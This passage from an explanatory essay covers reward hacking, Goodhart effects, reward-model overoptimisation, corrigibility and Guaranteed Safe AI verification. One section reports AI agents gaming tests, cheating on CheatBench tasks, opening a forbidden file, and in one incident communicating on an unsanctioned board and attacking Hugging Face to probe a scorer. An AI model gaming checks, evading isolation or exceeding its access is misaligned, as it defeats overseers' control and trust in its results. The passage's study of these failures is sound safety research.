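The attic-and-bedroom proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random, because it can then rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1.

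Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If a set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions that are unhackable with respect to each other on it must rank its policies identically, unless one of them is trivial, meaning that it values all those policies equally. A set is open, roughly, if any small change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The policies that give every action some chance form an open set. So, unless the true reward is itself trivial, a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or values them all equally.

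The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. In the cleaning example, a policy is a point in a cube whose three coordinates are the probabilities of cleaning each room. A reward function is a direction, and a policy's value increases as the policy moves in that direction. The attic-and-bedroom proxy points along (1, 1, 0) and the true reward along (1, 1, 1), 35 degrees apart. A step raises the proxy if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the first direction, and lowers the true value if it makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the second. Some steps do both unless the two directions are the same. The two values change in opposite ways along 20 per cent of all directions for this proxy, and along 30 per cent for the attic-only proxy. A policy inside the cube can move a little in any direction, so it can take a step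 that raises the proxy and lowers the true value.

Considering only policies that score well does not help either, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score still contains an open set. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

### Finite sets of policies

The theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies, such as the eight ways to clean or not clean three rooms. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof starts with the true reward and gradually changes it into one that reverses the order of two policies. Just before the order flips, the two policies tie, and a proxy that treats them as equal has not yet reversed anything. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this finite-set result is missing a condition. In the rare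 and easily excluded case where the policies' visit counts all lie on one line, the first tie makes every policy tie, and the proxy becomes trivial.

This result is of limited use to a designer because the proof builds the proxy from the true reward, which the designer does not have. The proxy may also differ very little from the true reward. For example, a world with two situations and two actions has four deterministic policies. A simplified reward can treat two of them as equal, but if it treats three as equal, it must treat all four as equal.

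Restricting the set of policies further makes a guarantee easier to prove but weaker. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected proxy is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is best under the corrected proxy. This gives a useful guarantee that the latter policy is no worse than the reference policy. But training may stop at some other policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

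The definition is also very strict. A single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely the system is to find them. The definition even counts cases where a policy with a low proxy score would do enormous good. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that experiments are needed to show how often hacking occurs and how much damage it does.

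### When more optimisation makes things worse

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised proxies at varying distances from a known true reward in small simulated worlds. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. This pattern is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control.

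Their geometric explanation treats the possible policies as a solid with flat faces, like the cube. Inside the solid, moving straight towards a higher proxy value also raises the true value if the directions in which the two values rise fastest are less than 90 degrees apart. When the policy reaches a face, it has to slide along it, which may lower the true value.

For example, suppose a robot has one hour to divide between the attic and the other rooms. The proxy gives 2 points per hour in the attic and 1 elsewhere, but the true value is 1 point per hour in the attic and 2 elsewhere. If the robot starts idle and follows the steepest increase in the proxy, it adds attic work and other work in a ratio of 2 to 1. This fills the hour with 40 minutes in the attic and 20 elsewhere, for a proxy value of 1.67 and a true value of 1.33. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving time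 from the other rooms to the attic. It ends up spending the whole hour in the attic, which raises the proxy value to 2 and lowers the true value to 1.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that one can avoid the fall by stopping early. If the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, the system should stop when:

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

Here ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example, θ is 37 degrees and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance before the hour is full and by 0.71 afterwards, so the robot stops at 40 minutes, the best point on its path. If the designers wrongly believed θ was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.39 and the robot would continue to the worse policy.

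In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to be cautious because it protects against a fall in every true reward within the angle, even though most of those rewards would have kept rising. The guarantee allows for a wrong proxy, but it still assumes that someone knows how wrong the proxy can be.

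### A small average error in a learned reward

For many tasks, developers train a reward function instead of writing one by hand. They collect people's judgements of a language model's responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They can then estimate the reward model's average error on the kind of responses the language model usually gives. But optimisation favours the responses with the highest predicted reward, and these include the ones whose reward the model overestimates most.

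Consider rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward model that is exactly right about all but 1 in 10,000 responses. It gives those a perfect 1 when they deserve 0, and it gives every other response less than 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001. A simple way to use it is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the user receives the one with the highest predicted reward. The user gets a worthless response whenever at least one of the N is overrated:

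| Responses sampled (N) | Chance that the user gets a worthless response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

The reward model is the same in every row, and so is its average error on ordinary responses.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. Let ε be the square root of the mean squared error, and compare best-of-N with some better policy. If N is large enough, the shortfall in true reward is, up to a constant factor, at most:

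C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε

C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how rarely the original model gives the better policy's responses. If the better policy always gives an answer that the original model gives 1 time in 1,600, C is 1,600. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, where the bound covers the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow with √N, so this growth is not just a result of a loose bound.

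Every method of choosing among responses has cases where the shortfall is at least ¼ × √C × ε. With C = 1,600 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.1, or ten times ε. The shortfall is greatest when the original model hardly ever gives the best answers, because errors on those answers barely affect the average.

Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, comes within a constant factor of this limit. It chooses among responses at random, favouring those with high predicted reward, but caps how much more likely any response can become. If the cap is tenfold, an overrated response that the model writes once in 10,000 times is returned at most about once in 1,000, however many responses the model writes. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate at large N, but this method did not. To reach the best possible bound, though, the user has to set the cap using ε and C, which may both be unknown.

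### Limited optimisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a similar safeguard in 2016 for agents in general. A quantilizer ranks the actions that some trusted source might take and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the source's, even if the ranking is completely wrong about which actions are harmful.

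The guarantee needs no assumption about the proxy, but it depends heavily on the trusted source. If the source makes a disastrous choice 1 time in a million, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent makes a disastrous choice at most 1 time in 10,000. An agent that makes 10,000 choices a year this way could then cause one disaster a year on average. In practice the source would probably be a network trained to imitate people, and few data sets are large enough to confirm that such a network behaves acceptably in all but one case in a million. The method also loses most of the benefit of actions that the source takes much less often than 1 time in 100.

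Developers of language models use a softer limit. They train the model to maximise predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this works only for some kinds of error. It treats the predicted reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, there are policies with arbitrarily high predicted reward, almost no penalty and no more true value than the original model.

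This is because raising the probability of a rare response from q to α adds a penalty of roughly α × ln(α/q). Suppose an error larger than x occurs with probability 1/x². An error larger than 1,000 then occurs 1 time in a million. A policy that produces such an error 1 time in 1,000 gains at least 1 in average predicted reward, with a penalty below 0.007. A policy that produces an error larger than a million 1 time in a million also gains at least 1, with a penalty below 0.00002. Both policies behave exactly like the original model nearly all of the time.

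Errors that follow a bell curve are much safer. An error 1,000 standard deviations above average is so rare that the first of these policies would incur a penalty of about 500. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has such light tails and is independent of the true value, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound. They find the same contrast for an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold. Raising the threshold is similar to lowering q in a quantilizer. With heavy-tailed error, the average true value falls back to that of the original model as the threshold rises.

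Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models to find out which case applies. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 ordinary responses looked approximately normally distributed. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high reward. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have incurred a penalty of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues think that the other assumption, independence, fails in practice. For example, reward models may well overrate long or flattering answers, which can be worse.

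*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which hacking means getting less true reward than a reference policy. The proxy must have a known correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. A penalty based on how often the new policy visits each situation then gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Real proxies can meet this condition, unlike unhackability. But r depends on the true reward, so someone has to measure or assume r.

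### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent that knows its goal may be wrong has a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this precise in 2016 with the off-switch game. An agent has a plan of unknown value U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If the person allows the plan exactly when U is positive, then:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. For example, the agent may think a plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. On average, acting at once is then worth 4, switching off 0, and asking 9.

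The person can make some mistakes. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 9 − 14e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 36 per cent. The agent's own beliefs matter more. Suppose its learned model of human preferences is overconfident and assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the plan being good. The agent then values acting at 9.94 and asking a person who errs 1 per cent of the time at 9.89, so it acts without asking. The inequality still holds for a person who never errs, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to ask this one. For the agent to ask when it should, its uncertainty has to be accurate in unfamiliar cases, where learned models tend to be unreliable.

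### Writing corrigibility into the goal

Designers could instead specify corrigibility directly, whatever the agent believes about people. In a simple version, the agent receives 1,000 points if its off-switch still works at the end and up to 100 points for its task. An agent that maximises the total will never take an action that is certain to disable the switch, because it would lose 1,000 points to gain at most 100. The proof is valid, but it does not cover actions that only risk disabling the switch. A plan that earns all 100 task points but has a 9 per cent chance of breaking the switch loses 90 points on average, so it is still worth taking. To rule out risks above 1 in 10,000, the switch would have to be worth a million points.

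The designers could give the switch absolute priority, so that task points only break ties. The agent might then never do its task, because it could always reduce the risk to the switch slightly by guarding it. Either way, something has to determine whether the switch works. If a learned model does this from camera images, the agent can score well by reaching a state in which the model wrongly judges that the switch works, as in best-of-N sampling. The agent gains more from such an error when the switch is worth more points.

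Tests of corrigible behaviour can also mislead. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned a set of simple safety tests into text games, each with a visible score and a hidden measure of safety. Without training on the games, frontier models often earned high visible scores while doing badly on the hidden measure. In the game about being interrupted, they did well on both, but only because they had misunderstood the game. Reinforcement learning did not correct the failures in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because the models settled early on a strategy that earned reward and never tried the safe one.

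### Models that pursue the score

Recent language models often find ways to score well without doing the task as intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) that models were aware that their cheating was unwanted. Better knowledge of what people want would therefore not have been enough to prevent it. A year later, METR found so much cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that its main result, an estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, was barely usable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating.

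*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine agents on ten categories of work. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a clue that leads to something like a reference answer. Trying to use the clue counts as cheating, but noticing it does not. The table gives the cheating rates for five of the agents, in per cent, with the overall figure averaged over all ten categories.

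| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 |

These rates come from situations designed to tempt the agents, so they do not measure how often the agents cheat in ordinary use. GPT-6 Sol never cheated in software engineering but always cheated in knowledge work, which shows how poorly good behaviour in one kind of task predicts behaviour in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 21 text games with planted loopholes. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planned.

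Telling the agents not to cheat, or to submit their own work, often reduced cheating substantially but did not end it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when reminded to do its own work. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. In one assessment, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein. After a checker rejected seven of its designs, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action. Earlier models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found an opportunity.

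The most serious case began with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they could pass only by deceiving the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

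The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers. They did not use them because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents were therefore pursuing their own idea of what the scorer measured, which differed from both the actual score and the task. Even a proof that the actual score could not be hacked would not have covered that goal.

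## Whether the model of the world matches the world

A proof that a robot will not hurt anyone has to describe both the network and the world, including the robot's brakes, the floor and how fast people walk. One of the warehouse engineers' bridging assumptions was that this description of the world, called the world model, is accurate.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing AI safety on a model of the world. It defines a system as guaranteed safe if a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets a safety specification relative to that model. The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can occur, an upper bound on the probability of one, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computing time. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should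 allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

They argue against relying on tests because conditions change. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without an accident, but other drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

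Each of the three parts can be more or less rigorous, and the paper ranks the options:

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a learned black-box simulator; 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
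| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 4: a logical formula with learned networks for some of its terms | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: ad hoc tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever; 9: a proved bound on the chance of failure | 10: a proved bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

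Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above, where one knows, after a finite time, how much remains unchecked. A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviour and proving that the system meets the specification for all of it. The warehouse robot's model would allow a worker to take any path at up to, say, 1.5 metres per second, rather than predict a particular one.

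The framework does not require a perfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification for n steps within the model, then:

P(the specification holds in the world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and the robot makes ten decisions a second. The guarantee is 99 per cent after ten seconds and 37 per cent after 17 minutes. Keeping it at 99 per cent for an hour would require an ε of about 1 in 3.6 million. Most errors in a model cause no harm, so the real risk may be much lower. But ε also has to hold for the situations the system itself creates. A planner that searches for the best predicted result will favour plans for which the model overestimates the result, just as best-of-N sampling favours responses that a reward model scores too highly.

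### The learned parts of the description

Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but they would need help from machine learning to model a warehouse, a hospital or an economy. A verifier usually cannot handle every possible position and speed separately, so it works with a coarse description that groups them into a finite number of cells. Dalrymple expects training to produce most or all of these groupings. At level 4 of the specification, learned networks also determine what words such as "person" refer to.

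The two uses of learning carry different risks. If the cells are too coarse but the model still allows everything that can happen, the bound on harm comes out too high and the engineers don't deploy a useful robot. If a network marks a cell as empty when someone is standing in it, the bound comes out too low. The verifier may then prove that the robot enters an occupied cell less than once in a million hours, but the proof covers only the cells that the network marks as occupied. All the doubts about whether a learned variable matches a human concept apply to the network's "occupied" label.

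Dalrymple and colleagues accept that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. One of their remedies is to have language models write the world model as a readable program, which experts then audit. They expect this to be easier than understanding the AI system itself, because a domain's rules can be much simpler than the skill of acting well in it. The one-page rules of chess, for example, are shorter than a program that plays it well.

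### An aircraft that taxis by camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) presents such a proof, using a learned world model. A neural network steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. The aircraft's state is two numbers, its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. Existing tools can verify a controller that receives those two numbers directly, but this one receives the brightness of each of the 128 pixels in a small image. Most combinations of 128 brightness values are not images the camera would record, and no formula specifies which images it would record from a given position.

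The researchers therefore trained a generator G to produce runway images. It takes p, θ and a short list of extra numbers z, which account for the differences between images taken from the same position. Joining the generator to the controller c gives one network with only a few inputs. A verifier can then establish statements of this form:

for every z in Z, c(G(p, θ, z)) lies in U(p, θ)

Here Z is the permitted range of the extra numbers and U(p, θ) is a range of steering commands. The researchers used the range of commands and the equations for the aircraft's movement to calculate every position the aircraft might reach next, then repeated the calculation from those positions. This proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

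The proof covers a real image x, taken at position p and heading θ, only if G(p, θ, z) = x for some z in Z. Almost no real image meets this condition exactly. In the verified version, z is a pair of numbers, so the generator has four inputs and its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. Camera noise alone moves nearly every real image off that surface.

Engineers could allow for this with a margin. Suppose every real image is within a distance r of a generated image for the same position, and the steering command changes by at most L per unit of distance. The real command is then within L × r of the verified range. If each of the 128 pixels is off by 0.02, r is 0.23, and with L at 5 degrees the command could differ by 1.1 degrees. The engineers could widen U by that much and run the proof again. But they can estimate r only from recorded images, and the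 estimate is of little use for fresh snow if nobody recorded any.

An image can also look normal, and so pass a check for unusual images, but correspond to the wrong position. Suppose a work crew repaints the centre line two metres too far to the left. An aircraft in the true centre then records the image that the generator would produce for an aircraft two metres to the right, so the controller steers left.

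*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems using Composition and Unrolling* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the proof feasible. The researchers reduced the original colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale. This does not weaken the proof if the real controller receives the same reduced images, but each pixel then stands for about 560 original ones, so a small obstacle can disappear. The researchers also replaced their first image generator, which modelled the camera, with a smaller network that imitates it and is easier for the verifier to analyse, so the proof covers only the images that the smaller network produces.

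### Viruses, bodies and brains

The movement of an aircraft on a runway is at least easy to model, but *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that the most serious threats from AI are not. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for example, a system that approves a DNA sequence for synthesis only after verifying that its risk of harm is below a set bound. According to Dickson, the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating it for a single year would mean covering about 10¹⁸ times as many minutes of cell life, and human cells are more complicated.

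A simulation also needs a starting state. Dickson notes that a Google research effort took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about a million petabytes.

These figures count against exact prediction. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that safety rarely requires it. A model can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without saying what it will be, and often without complete data about the starting state. What matters is that the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps much that cannot. If R is the set of real possibilities and M the set that the model allows, the argument is:

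R ⊆ M, and every outcome in M is safe, so every outcome in R is safe

The verifier proves the second premise. The first is a claim about the world, so evidence for it has to come from science and measurement.

Ammann suggests checking every protein that a virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells. One would model each pair within a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius and check whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. If none could, the virus would be unable to infect people. Because the rule overapproximates the danger, it would also ban some useful gene therapies. It needs far less computation than simulating a body, but it assumes that the list of surface proteins is complete and that proteins cannot enable entry together when neither could alone. It also covers only infection. One of Dickson's examples is a harmful sequence that someone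 inserts directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which does not need a viral protein to enter them.

A commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a much stronger proposal than the one in the paper, which also mentions machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That guarantee is far easier to specify because it can refer to a list of known sequences, but it would not cover a pathogen missing from the list.

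The two sides agree on some threats. Dickson points out that a chatbot's answer might end up in a speech or in an email to anyone in the world, so a developer could not know whose mind to include in the world model. A genuine photograph can also mislead when someone shows it out of context. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots either, and recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics. They still disagree about how much this narrower use would help. Dickson thinks it leaves out most of the threats that matter, while Ammann expects secure infrastructure to limit the damage a hostile AI system could do.

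Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the framework, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He argues that engineers can design new systems whose safety is easy to prove, instead of having to verify existing ones. The warehouse could, for instance, use a robot too light to hurt anyone, or put a fence between the robot and the workers. Neither would require a model of how people behave. Omohundro adds that physicists have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that engineers have built reliable models on them. Sceptics reply that these models rest on separate approximations for each use and on a lot of measurement. For example, nobody could have used particle physics alone to predict the forms that ice takes under pressure.

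Designers also have less control over how a system affects things they did not build. One critic gives the example of a program that sends only ordinary requests to other people's databases. A proof can establish that the program sends nothing else, but proving that it does no harm would require knowing that no database on the internet has a bug that such requests could trigger.

### Solving the problem or moving it

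Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has to show that the model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds therefore thinks the proof only shifts the problem to the model, and that the effort would be better spent working out directly what could go wrong.

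Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so others can challenge them. They add that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That is plausible, but such a model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form nobody can audit.

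Moving a problem is worthwhile if it becomes easier, which depends on the case. For the robot that Corsi and colleagues verified with laser distances, the remaining questions are about lasers and motors, which engineers know how to test. For the taxiing aircraft, the remaining question is whether the generator covers every image the camera might capture, and this may be no easier than testing the controller. Suppose tests show that the controller fails in at most 1 in 10,000 runs, but engineers can show only that the generator misses something important in at most 1 in 1,000. The proof then gives a weaker bound on the failure rate than the tests did.

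Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers. That is still true of the tools in the 2026 verification competition. But the framework does not always require verifying the model itself. A verifier can check each plan the model proposes, just as a person can check a sum without understanding how someone else worked it out.

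If the large model is hostile, it might choose plans that pass the check but exploit something the world model leaves out. Ammann would therefore require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The model can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical tasks have a single solution, so Ammann would also accept a limit on the model's choice. A model that picks one of 1,000 acceptable plans can still convey about ten bits.

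### Things that no model lists

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objects that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a system would need a perfect measure of its own ignorance. Random variation under familiar conditions is manageable, but it is much harder to allow for things the designers never considered, such as a kangaroo on the road or a new kind of scooter. Methods for detecting novelty work on a network's representations, so they can succeed only if those representations separate the unfamiliar from the familiar. If a network gives a kangaroo the same activations as a bush, no later check on the activations can tell them apart. Dietterich believes that this separation cannot be guaranteed, and that the best approach is to train on as much variety as possible.

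A defender of provable safety for cars accepted this as a general claim but argued that it does not rule out narrower claims, such as a proof that a car will not cause an accident under stated assumptions. Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions.

Engineers can also check some assumptions while a system is running. A runtime monitor compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ too much. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, though nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error. A monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as the simulation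 predicts. The backup has to be able to bring the system to a safe state, because switching off is not always safe, for example in a moving car.

One such design, the black-box simplex architecture, reduces how far ahead the verifier has to check. It checks that, for at least the next two steps, the backup could still take over and prevent harm. This does not prove that the advanced controller is safe for the whole day.

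Suppose the warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second, makes ten decisions a second, and needs one second and one metre to stop. It travels another 0.4 metres in the two steps (0.2 seconds) before the backup takes over. In the 1.2 seconds before the robot comes to rest, a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres. So the backup has to take over before the distance between them falls below 3.2 metres. This holds whatever the advanced controller does, so nobody needs to understand its network.

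The backup also relies on a world model. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs two seconds and two metres to stop, and the safe distance rises to 5.7 metres. A monitor that checks how the robot slows down will detect the problem only after braking has begun, at 3.2 metres. The engineers could add a sensor for water or test the brakes every few minutes, but only if they had thought of wet floors. Monitors work best when a model's errors show up in the readings well before they cause harm.

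Another way to prepare for errors is to keep several models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the framework, proposed in 2024 a cautious AI scientist that would estimate how probable each theory of the world is given the data, rather than commit to one. Suppose that, given the data, there is a 95 per cent probability that workers stay behind a yellow line and a 5 per cent probability that they cross it when they are in a hurry. A plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone under the first theory and a 1 in 10 chance under the second. The plan looks safe under the first theory alone, but the chance of harm averaged over both is about 1 in 200. A still more cautious system would judge the plan by the worst theory that the data have not ruled out.

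Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually impossible, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training large neural networks to approximate them. They expect the approximation to approach the right answer with more computing, but after any limited amount of training it may still miss a plausible theory. This kind of caution also helps only if at least one of the theories is close to the truth, and all of them may leave out something relevant, such as a kangaroo. Some researchers therefore use sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, so that a model doesn't have to specify how likely each value of an unknown quantity is.

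### What guarantees under changing conditions assume

Some theorems allow the world to differ from the training data by a limited amount. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, state one for a predictor trained on a distribution P and used on another distribution Q:

average loss on Q ≤ average loss on P + ρ × L

The loss is a penalty between 0 and 1 for a bad prediction. ρ is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs, which is the average distance inputs would have to move to turn one collection into the other. L limits how fast the loss can change as changes in the input alter the prediction, and a verifier can calculate it from the network's weights. If the average loss is 0.01 in training, ρ is 0.02 and L is 5, the average loss under the new conditions should be at most 0.11.

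Gokavarapu and colleagues describe their assumptions as "the price of certifiability". Someone has to set ρ, either by deciding how large a change the system should tolerate or by estimating it from samples of the new conditions, and engineers cannot sample lighting that nobody has installed yet. L also has to be small. If the best available limit on L is 50 instead of 5, the bound on the loss rises above 1 and guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of inputs may change but the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same.

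These assumptions are not sufficient, because the proof leaves out changes in the right answer from one input to the next. For example, a detector trained on images of empty aisles might always answer "nobody here". Its training loss is 0, and L is also 0 because its answer never changes. If every image in a new warehouse shows a person, covariate shift holds, since the same image would have the same right answer in either place. The theorem then gives a loss of 0, but the actual loss is 1.

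The inequality does hold if every input keeps its right answer as it moves. Otherwise it needs another term. If the probabilities of the right answers change by at most K per unit of distance between inputs, the bound becomes:

average loss on Q ≤ average loss on P + ρ × (L + K)

K depends on the task, not the network, so no analysis of the weights can reveal it. K is large whenever a small change to an image changes what people see in it, as with the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues.

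### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, which was to use frontier AI to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent act only within limits backed by proofs. The programme was meant to refute three claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI systems with such proofs could not compete with others, and that nobody would use them. Dalrymple hoped for a demonstration in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

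Much of this has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled the funding round for its machine-learning work because the abilities it had planned to develop would probably arrive anyway. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, but the first round of projects, including one on the supply of medicines, is continuing.

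*Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, lists Ammann as the programme's current director and Dalrymple as an adviser. The programme ends in late 2027. It still aims to cover physical systems as its tools improve, and it intends to build runtime monitors that check observations against the model. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, active work includes an Oxford project on certifying AI agents in the world, and funding for cybersecurity remains open.

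We can now compare several forecasts from 2024 with events. Omohundro reported that experts expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and AI has since passed that level. The programme had also assumed that high-risk AI with both civilian and military uses might not become openly available. ARIA describes that hypothesis as falsified on its *Safeguarded AI* page. In his first plan, Dalrymple hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely.

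Dickson predicted in 2024 that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world would not arrive in the near term. ARIA's programme has not yet produced a counterexample, but it turned away from physical applications because AI was advancing so quickly, not because an attempt at such a guarantee had failed. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs much more than with models and specifications. The revised plan partly supports this view. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to check carefully.

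## What proofs about software have left out in practice

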